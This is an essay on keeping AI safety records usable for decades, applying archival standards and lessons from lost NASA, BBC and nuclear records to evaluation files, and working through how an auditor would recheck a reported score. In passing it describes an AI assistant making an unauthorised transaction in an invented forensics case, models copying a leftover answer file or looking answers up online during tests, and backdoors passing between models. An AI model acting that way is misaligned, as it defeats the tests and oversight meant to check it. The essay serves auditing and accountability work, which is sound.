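# Keeping the Safety Records of AI Systems Usable for Decades

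## What has to last, and for whom

AI companies, outside testers and regulators all produce safety records, such as test results, descriptions of how developers trained a model, and reports of things that went wrong. People use most of these records to make a decision within weeks. Some will still matter decades later, when the company may have closed, its staff may have moved on, and the software then in use may not open its files.

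An auditor in 2046 may want to know whether a developer in 2026 had good grounds for judging a model safe to release. The auditor will need evidence of what the developer knew and did at the time. Later events cannot answer the question, because a model may cause harm despite careful work or prove harmless despite a reckless release.

The auditor would first want to know who made the release decision, what level of risk they had agreed to accept, and who objected. Evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, inform that decision. For each evaluation, the auditor would want the tasks, the transcripts (full logs of every run, with prompts, outputs and the model's calls to outside tools) and the grader (the person, program or model that decided whether an output counted as a success). The auditor would also want the scaffold, the software that gives a model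 tools, memory and instructions, because the same model can score much higher with a better scaffold. The remaining records are the training documentation, reports of incidents before release and, if they survive, the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model together with the code that runs them.

### Six ways a record fails

A record is information that an organisation keeps as evidence of what it did, found or decided. Every item on the auditor's list can fail as evidence in any of these ways.

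| Failure | What the auditor might meet in 2046 |
|---|---|
| Lost | The developer closed in 2031, and nobody paid for the storage account that held the transcripts. |
| Unreadable | The transcripts exist, in a database format that no current program opens. |
| Unprovable | The results file opens, but nobody can show that it dates from 2026 and is not a later, kinder version. |
| Unfindable | The transcripts sit among nine million files, and no index links them to the release. |
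| Forbidden | An archive holds the training documentation, and a confidentiality agreement or a security rule stops the auditor from seeing it. |
| Incomprehensible | The auditor reads "score: 0" and cannot tell whether the model failed the task, refused it or crashed. |

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for the legal treatment of AI systems, has auditors test a system's conduct records for both integrity and completeness, because the audited organisation produced those records itself. Integrity means that nobody altered the files. A hash, a short number that a program computes from a file and that in practice changes if the file changes, helps to show this. It can't show completeness, which means that no records were left out. If a developer recorded twelve hundred transcripts and dropped the worst two hundred, the remaining thousand would all be genuine but would prove little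 about the system's conduct.

Ageing technology is only one reason digital records are lost. *About the Bit List*, the Digital Preservation Coalition's introduction to its register of endangered kinds of digital material, lists obsolescence and decaying media as causes of loss, along with accountability, policy and business processes. The 2024 edition adds that strict cybersecurity requirements make it harder to work with old files and programs. Protecting records against one risk can also create another. For example, encrypting a dangerous transcript keeps thieves from reading it, but nobody can read it if the key is lost.

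### More than a backup

A backup is a recent copy that lets an organisation resume work after a disk fails or someone deletes a folder. If an auditor in 2046 can't open a database or tell what its zeros mean, restoring a backup of it won't help. Many backup systems also overwrite old copies on a schedule, so if no one notices that a file was deleted, it eventually disappears from the backups too.

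Digital preservation is the continuing work that keeps digital material accessible for as long as people need it. In a 2023 talk, the Digital Preservation Coalition stressed three parts of its own, similar definition: preservation is a managed process rather than a single event, it aims at access as well as storage, and it lasts as long as necessary, which does not mean keeping everything or keeping it forever.

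A safety record can outlast access to the model it describes. Model retirement is the date after which a provider no longer serves a model, whether or not its weights survive. It comes early, at a median of 16.4 months after release according to *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026). After that date, a reviewer may be able to read what the model did but not test what it would have done with a different prompt.

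The model's replacement is a poor substitute for it. Siddiqui gave several models the same 50 approve-or-decline cases, and Ku compared the answers from Llama 3.3 70B with those from GPT-OSS 120B, which the hosting company Groq recommended as its replacement. The replacement reversed 19 of the 50 decisions. The two models ran with different length limits and reasoning settings, which may explain some of the difference. Random variation explains very little of it, because when Siddiqui repeated cases on the same model, only about two answers in 300 departed from that model's usual decision.

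### The OAIS model on one evaluation file

Most thinking about long-term digital archives starts from the Open Archival Information System (OAIS) model. The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), a body of the world's space agencies, wrote it, and it is also the international standard ISO 14721. The third and current edition, ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025), replaced the 2012 edition. An OAIS is an organisation with staff, policies and systems that has accepted responsibility for keeping information usable by a particular group of people. "Open" means that the standard is developed in open forums, and an OAIS may restrict access as much as it chooses. The model does not prescribe software or a storage method.

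Suppose that in March 2026 a developer tests whether its model can break into a practice computer network. The model attempts each of 200 tasks five times, producing 1,000 transcripts. The grader counts 31 successes, so the developer reports a success rate of 3.1 percent.

The developer, as producer, sends the archive a submission information package. Existing tools collect much of what should go into it. *OASIS* (2026), a platform on which language models grade work against a rubric, saves each run's configuration, a list of the input files, the exact rubric, the prompts as sent, the model's identity and raw outputs, and the scores that the software extracted from those outputs. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026), a framework for testing AI systems in regulatory sandboxes, stores results with details of the system, the datasets and the test settings. Its designers intend the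 data to move between database programs but have not tested this, and a record that has to last twenty years will probably need to move to a new database.

From the submission the archive builds an archival information package, the version it preserves. This contains the transcripts and results, whatever a future reader needs to make sense of them, and five kinds of supporting information. For the intrusion test they would be:

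- provenance: who ran the test, who has held the files since and what they did to them;
- context: why the developer ran it, and which release decision relied on it;
- reference: a permanent identifier for the package;
- fixity: the hashes that would reveal an undocumented change;
- access rights: who may see the working attack steps.

When the auditor asks in 2046, the archive produces a dissemination information package. It might contain the results table, the 31 successful transcripts with the most dangerous passages removed, and evidence linking each copy to the original submission.

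CCSDS's *Reference Model for an Open Archival Information System (OAIS)* (2020), the draft that led to the current edition, lists six responsibilities that separate an OAIS from a mere store of files. Each one sets a requirement for this file.

1. *Negotiate for and accept appropriate information.* Archive and developer agree beforehand that all 1,000 transcripts will come, not only the 31 successes or a flattering sample.
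2. *Obtain sufficient control.* The archive needs the legal right to copy the files and convert them to new formats. If another company owns the grader, the archive needs that company's permission too.
3. *Determine the designated community.* These are the future users who should be able to understand the file. The archive must also decide what knowledge it can assume in them.
4. *Make the information independently understandable.* The auditor should be able to work out what the 3.1 percent means without finding the engineer who wrote the test.
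5. *Follow documented policies against all reasonable contingencies.* One such contingency is the end of the archive itself. Nobody deletes anything outside an approved policy.
6. *Make the information available.* Users receive copies that they can trace to the original, with evidence of authenticity.

The list has changed little between editions. *Mandatory Responsibilities*, from CLOCKSS, a working archive of scholarly publications, quotes an earlier edition whose opening items are almost word for word the same.

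The fourth responsibility is the hardest. It depends on what OAIS calls representation information, which is whatever a future user needs to make stored bits understandable. For example, one line of the results file records a score of 0 for the third attempt at task 17. To understand it, a reader has to know that the bits stand for text, how the text divides into columns, and what each column and the value 0 mean. The reader also needs the grader's instructions, because they defined what counted as success in this test. These explanations are themselves digital files, which need explanations of their own, and so on.

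Each explanation in an archive may itself need explaining, but the archive can stop at what its designated community, the users it is meant to serve, already knows. *Intelligent Knowledge Mining Framework* (2025) notes that the concept spares an archive from documenting all the background a discipline takes for granted.

In AI, that boundary moves quickly. An auditor in 2046 may never have seen a "system prompt", a term an engineer in 2026 understands without explanation. CCSDS recommends considering a broad community from the start, because explanations get harder to obtain over time. For safety records, a sensible choice would be an educated outsider, such as an investigator with general technical training but no experience of the models of 2026. The developer would have to write some extra pages, but at a time when the people who could write them still work there. The *FAIR Implementation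 Workshop* (2025) describes a new companion standard to OAIS that covers this early stage of preparing information for long-term use.

The third edition also makes understandability easier to test. ISO's list of changes includes preservation objectives, which are specific things a user should be able to do with the information. For the intrusion test, one objective could be that a computer science graduate who has never met the developer can count the successes in the transcripts and get 31. An archive could try this when the file arrives, and again every five years with a new graduate.

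Some preservation specialists doubt that OAIS can handle AI at all. The speaker in the Digital Preservation Coalition talk asked whether an archive could take in something as large and distributed as an AI system, and whether it could ever get the representation information, given that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 withheld the architecture, the hardware and the training method. According to *A Use Case Lens on Digital Cultural Heritage* (2025), preserving AI means dealing with the models, their training data, the infrastructure and software dependencies such as PyTorch, a standard library for building and running models.

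These doubts are serious for running systems but less so for evaluation records. OAIS does work for self-contained documents and data, according to the same talk, and a well-made evaluation file can be self-contained. The problem comes back when a record depends on something outside it. If a second model graded the 1,000 attempts and the developer kept only its verdicts, the auditor can read the verdicts but can't check them. If the developer also keeps the full outputs, a person can at least grade them again.

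### Who the future users are

A regulator in 2046 will want to know whether a developer met the rules in force in 2026, and may be checking twenty developers at once. It will need summaries it can compare and ready access to the underlying files. In court, one side has a strong reason to challenge the record, so proof of origin and chain of custody (the documented history of who held a record and what they did to it) matter more there than anywhere else. The Digital Preservation Coalition's 2025 Bit List already classes digital evidence used in investigations and court proceedings as critically endangered.

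Accident investigators want the raw sequence of events, and their conclusions depend on how much of the evidence they can access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider has the weights and training data, so it can test whether somebody poisoned the training. The firm has its own logs, prompts and stored documents, so it can look for a malicious instruction but cannot inspect the model. An outside regulator sees only inputs and outputs, and reaches the least certain conclusion of the three. It may also be hard to prove which version of the model acted, because providers can update a model silently. The paper lists this among the field's open problems.

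Twenty years later the provider, who had the best view, may no longer exist. Everyone then sees only as much as the archive kept.

Later developers may want to rerun an old test on a new model or find out where a defect came from. Tonkin and Tourte's *Challenges in Data Preservation for AI and ML Systems* describes how such attempts go wrong: the documentation leaves out a step, a particular version of a service is no longer available, people have withdrawn their data, or the same experiment gives different results on another computing platform. Developers can accept imperfect proof of authenticity far more easily than a court can, but a missing software version may make their work impossible.

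Historians are the users whose questions are hardest to predict. *Preserving AI* (Wiegert, 2025) summarises Thomas Padilla's argument that closed, constantly changing AI systems may leave future scholars with a profound gap in understanding how AI shaped society. Historians would value dull records, such as the results of a routine test that found nothing or the minutes of a meeting where everyone agreed.

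OAIS allows a designated community to contain several groups, and safety records need that. The groups' demands sometimes conflict. A court wants the original file untouched, while a historian would accept a converted copy that opens. An archive can satisfy both by keeping the original beside each conversion, though this takes more storage.

### Whether old AI records will matter

There is a decent case for throwing most of these records away. AI changes so fast that a model from 2026 will be obsolete in 2046. Its 97 percent failure rate on a set of intrusion tasks will be no guide to the systems then in use, and the tasks themselves will probably look trivial. The archive also costs money every year that could pay for testing current models, and its files contain personal data and attack methods that could leak.

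This is right about prediction, and nobody should keep old evaluations to learn what new models can do. But the auditor and most of the users above have a different purpose.

A system that recommends cancer treatments can cause harm that doctors recognise only years later. A model can also stay in use long after its developer retires it, because anyone with a copy of published weights can keep running it in a product. Legal claims follow the harm, so they may arrive after a fixed retention period has run out, such as the ten years that EU law sets for certain documents. A developer who acted carefully has as much to lose from missing records as the people its system harmed.

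Developers also use old models to make new ones, by fine-tuning them, training on their outputs, or using them as graders. A backdoor or the effects of poisoned data may pass from one model to the next this way. An investigator who finds the fault in a later model then has to trace it back through earlier models that are no longer in use. Nobody knows how often this will happen over twenty years. But a record of which models were used to make which is small compared with the weights and transcripts, so the argument that records cost too much to keep hardly applies to it.

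The reason for keeping records that depends least on something going wrong is that they let people check developers' forecasts. Every release decision includes a forecast, such as that serious misuse is unlikely or that a safeguard will hold. Suppose developers gave a 5 percent chance of serious harm to each of 40 releases. If those forecasts were accurate and the releases were independent, about two should have led to serious harm, and there would be only about a 1.4 percent chance of six or more. Six or more would therefore be good evidence that the developers had been overconfident. Anyone making that comparison needs all 40 forecasts in their original words and numbers. If six releases led to serious harm, a rule that keeps records only after an incident would discard the files on the other 34, and no one could work out the rate.

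## How technical records have been lost before

No AI system like today's has been out long enough for a twenty-year audit, so evidence on how such records fail has to come from older fields. Four cases are well documented, in large part by the people who searched for the records: NASA's recordings of the first moonwalk, its photographs of possible landing sites, a British multimedia survey of 1986, and the design records of American nuclear power plants. The moonwalk recordings are almost certainly lost for good, while much of the rest was recovered, though doing so was expensive.

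### The Apollo 11 tapes

The camera that filmed Neil Armstrong's first steps in July 1969 produced 320 lines at 10 frames a second, a format no television network could show. American broadcasts used 525 lines at 30 frames a second. Equipment on the ground converted the signal for live broadcast, which badly blurred the picture. In case the live relay failed, engineers at three tracking stations, one in California and two in Australia, also recorded the unconverted signal of the moonwalk on about 45 reels of one-inch magnetic tape.

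The relay worked, so nobody needed the backup. The stations sent the reels to NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland. Staff there kept them for some months, judged that the Apollo programme no longer needed the data, and sent them to a federal records centre at Suitland.

For almost thirty years, nobody missed the Apollo 11 telemetry recordings. In 1997, a British author phoned John Sarkissian, a scientist at the Parkes observatory in Australia, to ask about the observatory's part in the mission. Without that call, the search for the recordings might never have started, according to NASA's 2009 final report on the search, *The Apollo 11 Telemetry Data Recordings*. In 2001, Sarkissian came across a Polaroid of a station monitor, and the picture was clearly sharper than anything the public had seen.

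The searchers, several of them retired engineers, had little information to work from. Goddard's transfer forms described boxes of letters and reports in detail, but often listed tapes only as "magnetic tapes", without the mission or type of data. The branch that handled the Apollo tapes had also done its own paperwork, outside the records office. Stan Lebar, who had managed the development of the camera, realised that a 14-inch reel would not fit a standard box, which cut the candidates from tens of thousands of boxes to about 5,000. In January 2006 a member of the Suitland staff found one damaged box at the back of a bottom shelf, containing nine tapes from Apollo 9.

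That box was marked with the number of the original transfer, which led to the paperwork. Goddard had deposited 2,614 containers under that number and had taken nearly all of them back, mostly in the 1970s. The withdrawal cards often named the borrower only as "NASA Goddard". The manager who had received the tapes died in 1997. A successor remembered detailed logbooks but not what had happened to them.

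Richard Nafzger, who led the search, found the most likely explanation in Goddard's old weekly reports. By the early 1980s manufacturers were selling tape whose coating peeled off, and NASA was badly short of good tape. One report from May 1981 includes a request for 164,220 reels. Between 1981 and 1983 Goddard withdrew 42,996 boxes of tape from Suitland, and a former division chief remembered telling staff to strip the labels from old tapes and erase them for reuse. Nafzger concluded that the moonwalk tapes had also been erased and reused.

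This inference has a gap. Most of the Apollo containers left Suitland years before the shortage, and nobody knows where they were in between. Nafzger admitted that he had no conclusive proof. Still, a search of more than eight years found no surviving tape of the moonwalk, and no other explanation fits as well. The searchers did find better copies of the broadcast version, at CBS News and elsewhere. NASA paid a film restoration company to clean them up and released 15 scenes for the fortieth anniversary.

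The search team also concluded that NASA had followed all its procedures for storing the tapes, which is more worrying than a breach would have been. Goddard's reviewers asked whether the programme still needed the data, and it did not. An AI developer who asks the same question about evaluation transcripts a year after the score went into a release report will probably get the same answer.

### The Lunar Orbiter tapes

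Before the Apollo landings, five unmanned Lunar Orbiter spacecraft photographed the Moon to find safe landing sites. Rusbridge (2009), writing for Britain's Digital Curation Centre, recounts that NASA worked from low-resolution versions of the pictures while the full-resolution images stayed on some 1,500 analogue tapes. Playing the tapes required an Ampex FR-900 drive, which cost $300,000 in the 1960s, according to CBS News' *Getting a new better look at old lunar images*.

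The tapes had decent official care throughout. The US National Archives held them from 1968 to 1987, and they moved to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in 1988, according to the Archives' *Shooting the Moon* (2018). Nancy Evans, an archivist at the laboratory, helped arrange the move and, with a team, acquired the last surviving drives that could play the tapes. Evans and Mark Nelson of Caltech got the drives running, according to *Restoring the Moon*, but NASA would not pay for the recovery and the project ended.

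When Evans retired, the drives were surplus, and Evans took them home. They spent the following years in a horse barn, according to the National Archives account, or in a garage beside a chicken run, according to *Lunar Orbiter Image Recovery Project, Data Recovery Review Store* on MoonViews, the recovery project's own site. In 2007 two enthusiasts, Dennis Wingo and Keith Cowing, took on the recovery. They found four drives, each about six feet tall, under dust and cobwebs, with an incomplete set of manuals. The tapes were shrink-wrapped on pallets in a climate-controlled warehouse. The team recovered images in far better resolution than the old prints and was still restoring them in 2014, according to MPR News' *Historic lunar photos rescued, restored* (2014).

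An institution kept the tapes, and a private person kept the only means of reading them. Either would have been nearly useless without the other, and for about twenty years nobody with a budget was responsible for both.

The accounts also disagree about the chain of custody. In a Los Angeles Times story excerpted in Physics Today's *Rescuing NASA's early lunar images* (2009), a clerk came to Evans in the 1970s with a truck-sized heap of tapes and said, "We usually destroy them." Evans forbade it. But according to the National Archives' dates, the Lunar Orbiter tapes were in Suitland until 1987, so either the story has the wrong decade or the clerk had different tapes. The discrepancy hardly matters for photographs of craters, but in a lawsuit over an AI system, opposing lawyers would challenge one like it first.

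### The BBC Domesday discs

In 1986 the BBC marked the 900th anniversary of the Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England, by publishing a new survey on two interactive videodiscs. More than a million people took part, according to the Science Museum Group, many of them schoolchildren who wrote about and photographed their own neighbourhoods. Reading the discs required a BBC Master computer with extra parts and a special player, which together cost around £4,000. Few schools could afford that, and only about 1,000 systems sold.

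At the launch of the Digital Preservation Coalition in February 2002, the broadcaster Loyd Grossman used the discs to illustrate how fast-changing technology could destroy historic records. Afterwards, Jeffrey Darlington of Britain's National Archives found that the archive's own system, a presentation copy from 1986, still worked. *Domesday Redux*, which Darlington wrote for Ariadne with two other rescuers, Andy Finney and Adrian Pearce, describes what followed.

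Pearce had found another working system in storage at the University of Brighton, but no technical documentation. Pearce wired the old computer to a modern PC and copied the files, some of which took more than 50 hours. The strain burned out the old computer's main circuit board, and Pearce had to find a replacement. The copying produced over 300 megabytes of text and raw code. Pearce worked out its structure by looking for patterns and by asking how a programmer in 1986 would have solved the same problem. Building a modern version took sixteen months.

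The pictures were recovered from videotape. Finney, who had produced the original discs, searched for the master tapes, and the earliest copies turned up in the loft of Peter Armstrong, who had headed the project. The BBC could still play them, and the resulting images were better than those on the discs. A separate university project, CAMiLEON, built an emulator, a program that imitates the old computer. Visitors to the Centre for Computing History's website *The BBC Domesday System* can now explore the discs in a browser through an emulator.

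The rescuers had access to the original producer, the project head's loft, and working hardware to check their results against, and they had the copyright holder's permission. They write that they were just in time and that nobody should take their project as a model for routine preservation. An archive with thousands of evaluation files can't spend sixteen months of a gifted programmer's time on each one.

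### Nuclear plants without their design bases

A nuclear plant's design basis sets out what each safety system must do and within what limits, and supporting calculations show that the equipment can do it. In 1985 and 1986, inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found American plants that could not readily produce this material and had been changing their equipment without it. Most of the records were on paper, and readability was not the problem.

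*An Assessment of Design Control Practices and Design Reconstitution Programs* (Imbro, 1991), an NRC survey, gives examples from three nuclear plants. Operators at Turkey Point in Florida believed that a backup nitrogen supply would keep certain emergency valves working for 15 to 20 minutes, but a test showed that it lasted six or seven. Fort Calhoun in Nebraska had disconnected two of the 60 cells in a safety battery, relying on a 1979 load estimate that left out equipment added since. Arkansas Nuclear One had dropped some check valves from its design because they were awkward in operation, although the NRC had approved the design on condition that it included them. The valves were meant to stop a single electrical fault combined with a broken steam pipe from emptying both steam generators.

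These power companies had lost track of their own designs in about fifteen years, a small fraction of the thousands of years that programmes to warn future generations about buried nuclear waste have to plan for.

Many plant owners had never held the records. Architects and reactor suppliers designed the plants and kept the files, and most owners of early plants saw no need to ask for them when the plant got its licence. Other calculations survived, but nobody could tell which system they belonged to or whether they were the final version. Some had never been done for that particular plant, because the designers had scaled up an earlier plant and left the supporting calculations in its files. The supplier that Imbro surveyed added that owners thought they had received the design basis at handover, when most of what they had received described what had been built, without the reasons. Much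 AI documentation likewise describes the model but leaves out why anyone thought a particular safeguard was strong enough.

One plant's architect closed its local office, and another company later absorbed the firm, which further complicated the search for documents. Imbro mentions this in a single sentence and does not report that any were lost in the merger.

The companies responded with what the industry called reconstitution. Staff and contractors searched the files of suppliers, architects and individual engineers, sometimes screening over a million documents for one plant. They summarised each system's design basis, redid some of the missing calculations and, in the better programmes, walked through the plant to check that it matched the summaries. One company put each summary at 1,500 staff hours and about $300,000, including field checks and new calculations. The companies in the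 survey planned between 18 and 84 summaries each, so at that price a programme would cost between $5 million and $25 million. Several times, a question raised during this work led to a plant shutdown or an urgent effort to show that the plant was still within its design basis. The supplier urged owners to hurry while its experienced engineers were still at work, because only they knew some of the reasons behind the designs. Fogbank, a warhead material that American weapons makers had to relearn how to produce, is a well-known example of the same problem.

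All this was voluntary, and the NRC was slow to press companies. In 1991 its staff decided that the existing rules were adequate. In 1993 it proposed a letter asking companies to describe their programmes voluntarily, but dropped the idea after all but one commenter called it unnecessary. It also cut back on specialised design inspections. Then in 1996 inspectors found serious mismatches between documents and equipment at Millstone and Haddam Neck in Connecticut, and faults in the safety analysis at Maine Yankee. All three Millstone reactors stayed shut for an extended period, partly because of these deficiencies, according to an NRC enforcement letter. The NRC conceded in its *Request for Information Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.54(f)* (1996) that voluntary efforts had not worked everywhere. It gave all operators 120 days to explain, under oath, why they believed their plants matched their design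 bases.

The danger can be overstated. The NRC's 2000 study, *Causes and Significance of Design-Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, screened 449 design-basis problems that operators reported in 1997 and classed 78 percent as posing minimal or no risk. It left out another 114, on earthquakes and fire, because the methods for estimating those risks were too uncertain. About 70 percent of the year's problems involved errors in the original design, so bad record-keeping did not create most of them. But good records would have made many of them easier to find, and the owners had to pay to establish which ones were harmless.

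### What caused the losses

| Cause | Apollo 11 | Lunar Orbiter | Domesday | Nuclear design bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media reuse | Probably decisive | None | None | None |
| Obsolete equipment | One known player left by 2004, still working | Severe: a few old drives left | Severe: few players sold, fewer working | Not a factor |
| Missing explanation | Vague labels crippled the search | Incomplete manuals | No technical documentation for the main rescuer | Decisive: calculations and reasons missing |
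| No owner | Nobody responsible for the tapes as historic video | Nobody funded tapes and drives together | No routine plan to move the data to new systems | Files split among owners, suppliers and architects |
| Deliberate disposal | Yes, as routine recycling | Narrowly avoided, by one account | None reported | None reported |

Obsolete equipment is the only plainly technical cause in the table. It did not destroy any records by itself, but it made recovery expensive and limited the time left for it. Even for Apollo, NASA had a machine ready to play the tapes if anyone had found them. In 2004, Goddard used it to play a reel that an Australian retiree had kept in a garage for 36 years, believing it was a copy of the moonwalk. The reel played without difficulty, but the owner had picked up the wrong one, and it contained chatter and simulation data from 1967.

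The other causes were decisions, or the lack of anyone responsible for making them. The International Atomic Energy Agency attributes the loss of nuclear design bases to inadequate configuration control, which is the routine work of updating documents as a plant changes. Technology contributed to the Apollo loss in another way, because defective new tape caused the shortage that made old tape worth erasing. A storage shortage could also lead people to delete AI transcripts. Someone would still have to approve the deletion, and would do so more readily if the transcripts were labeled only "eval logs".

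The lack of an owner and missing explanation appear as causes in all four columns. Missing explanation is the easier one to prevent. A technician in 1969 could have labeled 45 reels "moonwalk, original video" in an afternoon, but by 2006 nobody could recover that information at any price.

### The digital dark age

Grossman's warning is a version of a popular story, often called the "digital dark age", in which future generations can't read the records of the computer era because the formats and machines are obsolete. Domesday is the usual example. Paul Wheatley, who managed CAMiLEON, told The Independent that the discs had become a classic example of the dangers, but that emulation could preserve even something that complex.

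These cases are poor evidence for the story. Three of them were hardly digital, since both sets of NASA tapes were analogue recordings and the nuclear files were largely paper. Only Domesday mainly involved digital data, and its rescuers recovered that within twenty years. The only irreversible loss happened because people erased a medium they could still read.

The story may still be right that records become harder to recover over time. The laboratory with the last Apollo tape player was within months of closing when the searchers reached it. Domesday players are scarce and the discs are now deteriorating, according to the Centre for Computing History. Each rescue happened while a few machines and a few of the original people were left, and any of the rescues might have failed a decade later. One successful digital rescue is also weak evidence that others would succeed.

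AI records seem less likely to survive by luck. The Lunar Orbiter tapes lasted through twenty years of neglect because a tape in a cool warehouse costs little to store and needs no upkeep. Files in rented cloud storage are kept only as long as someone pays. A data centre is too large for a retiring engineer to keep at home, and taking the transcripts would probably break a confidentiality agreement. Encryption is another obstacle. Pearce's guesswork would not have opened an encrypted file without its key, and Neil Beagrie, then secretary of the Digital Preservation Coalition, warned in innovations-report's *CAMiLEON* that encryption and copy protection could make future rescues harder or even illegal.

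### The losses nobody counts

All four cases are known because somebody went looking, and usually because the material was famous. The moonwalk recordings filled about nine boxes, at roughly five tapes to a box, while Goddard withdrew nearly 43,000 boxes of tape in three years. Some of that tape may have held data that scientists would now want, but no one called to ask about it.

The nuclear figures show that a count of failures depends strongly on the effort put into finding them. Operators reported 155 design-basis problems in 1985 and 563 in 1997. The NRC study found that the jumps coincided with the regulator's inspections, surveys and warnings, and that from 1995 to 1997 plants generally reported more problems as they received more hours of engineering inspection. Of the 20 plants that reported none in 1997, 13 had received less than the median amount of inspection. This is only weak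 evidence of the same pattern, because about ten would be expected by chance.

Some kinds of loss are probably harder to notice than others. Routine disposal removes the labels along with the contents. When a company goes bankrupt, the people who would have noticed missing records lose their jobs at the same time. This may be why the nuclear survey gives the merger only one sentence, while the missing moonwalk recordings prompted a worldwide search. Successes are also undercounted, because people rarely write about files that open normally. The table therefore shows how records can fail, but it can't be used to reliably estimate how often each kind of failure happens.

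An archive of AI safety records could measure its own losses without this bias by testing a random sample. Each year, it could draw 100 records and ask someone to find, open and understand each one. If all 100 pass, the archive can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 percent of its records have failed. The sample has to come from a list made when the records were created, because a sample of the records the archive still holds would leave out any that were lost.

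## What to keep from a safety evaluation

An AI evaluation needs more documentation than a reel of tape, because its score depends on how the test was run, which the score alone doesn't show. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA 65B, a language model Meta released in 2023, has two published scores on the same test of general knowledge, 63.7 and 48.8 percent. The two testers had used different evaluation software, but a reader in 2046 who found only one of the scores would have no reason to doubt it.

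An invented example shows which records matter. A developer wants to know whether its new model can find and exploit flaws in business software. It writes 200 tasks, runs the model ten times on each, and reports a success rate of 41 percent. Before the test, its managers agreed that if the rate was 45 percent or more, they would delay the release until the company had added safeguards.

### The records each step creates

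| Step | Records | What a later reader can't settle without them |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Task files and reference answers, purpose of the test, the 45 percent threshold and the date it was set | Whether managers moved the threshold after seeing the score |
| Set-up | Model version and provider, system prompt, scaffold, sampling settings, safeguards on or off | Whether 41 percent describes the model that went on sale |
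| Trial runs | Every configuration tried, its score, and the reason for dropping it | Whether the developer chose a conveniently weak one |
| Final run | Attempts per task, transcripts, errors, time and token limits | Whether the model failed, refused or ran out of time |
| Grading | The grader's code or instructions, what it received, its verdict on every attempt | Whether the successes were real |
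| Exclusions | Tasks and attempts left out, by whom and why | Whether the exclusions flattered the result |
| Decision | The memo that drew the conclusion, and any objections to it | Whether anyone relied on the 41 percent at all |

The system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. Sampling settings control how the model picks its words, and the best known, temperature, controls how random the choice is.

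Evaluators already accept most of the technical items. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends keeping full logs of both the model's work and the grader's. It also recommends recording the model version, the provider, the settings and the commit, which identifies the exact version of the code, because people may be unable to interpret the logs in future without them. The guidance builds on a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026, and neither document is binding.

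The provider matters because companies can serve the same weights with different context lengths or levels of compression, which changes what the model can do. A model's name and version number therefore don't fully identify what the developer tested.

Trial runs are probably the easiest records to neglect. Before the final run, evaluators try different prompts and tools to bring out what the model can do. The International Network asks them to record the settings they discarded and to tune on different tasks from those used for the final score. In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer has a motive to stop tuning early, since a weak score lets it release the model. If the developer dropped a slower scaffold that reached 52 percent in a trial, the auditor needs to know.

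The decision memo is usually kept in email or board papers rather than with the evaluation logs, so an archive of the engineering team's files would miss it. Writing the evaluation's identifier in the memo, and the memo's identifier in the evaluation record, takes a minute and lets someone find either one from the other.

### What an auditor could do with 41 percent

A headline score of 41 percent alone gives an auditor almost nothing to check. If the report also lists 200 tasks and ten runs, the score should mean about 820 successes in 2,000 attempts. But it could mean that the model solved 82 tasks at least once in ten tries, which would make it a much weaker model.

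Assuming the first reading, the auditor might calculate a standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a result. Treating all 2,000 attempts as independent gives

√(0.41 × 0.59 / 2,000) ≈ 0.011

or 1.1 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval then runs from 38.8 to 43.2 percent, comfortably below the threshold. The trouble is that a model that solves a task once will often solve it again, so ten attempts at one task carry less information than single attempts at ten tasks.

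Per-task results fix this. Say the model solved 60 tasks in all ten attempts, 20 tasks in five, 30 tasks in four, and 90 tasks never. The auditor treats each task's success rate as one observation. The standard deviation of the 200 rates is 0.426, which gives

0.426 / √200 ≈ 0.030

or 3.0 points. The interval now runs from 35.1 to 46.9 percent and includes the threshold.

This calculation treats the 200 tasks as a sample of all the similar tasks the developer might have written. The auditor may instead want to know how much the score would change if someone reran the same 200 tasks. In that case, only the variation between attempts at the same task matters, and the standard error falls to about 0.6 points. The 1.1 points calculated from the headline figures is incorrect in both cases.

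The same file shows that the model solved 110 tasks, or 55 percent, at least once, and 60 tasks, or 30 percent, every time. Criminals who can retry an attack until it works would care about the 55 percent. A reader would need the design documents to tell whether the managers had average or eventual success in mind when they chose 45 percent.

NIST's report AI 800-3 describes a more elaborate approach using mixed models, a form of regression that can separate differences between tasks from other sources of variation. NIST staff applied it to 22 language models on three tests, and also used it to estimate how difficult each question was. An auditor could apply such methods to old results long after the language model was no longer available, if someone had kept the result for each question.

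An auditor cannot tell from per-task results why the model never solved 90 of the tasks. To find out, the auditor has to read the transcripts, and in this example finds three faults.

| Finding | Correction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | None | 820 / 2,000 = 41.0% |
| Twelve unsolved tasks lacked a file that the model needed | Drop the 12 tasks | 820 / 1,880 = 43.6% |
| On three tasks, the model found a leftover answer file and copied it every time | Drop the three tasks and their 30 successes | 790 / 1,850 = 42.7% |
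| The grader rejected 60 correct answers because of their formatting | Count them as successes | 850 / 1,850 = 45.9% |

The corrected score is above the 45 percent threshold. The standard error is still around three points, so the auditor can't conclude that the model's true rate was above the threshold, but the memo's claim that the result was safely below it was unjustified.

Faults of this kind are common in real evaluations. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from several testing organisations. A scoring bug in a set of tasks called HCAST understated Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16 percent. Other models looked up the answers online, or copied a fix from a later version of the code they were supposed to repair. Kirgis and colleagues also examined an airline customer-service test and concluded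 that, because of faulty and ambiguous tasks, it understated by nearly 50 percent how often leading models succeed in five out of five attempts.

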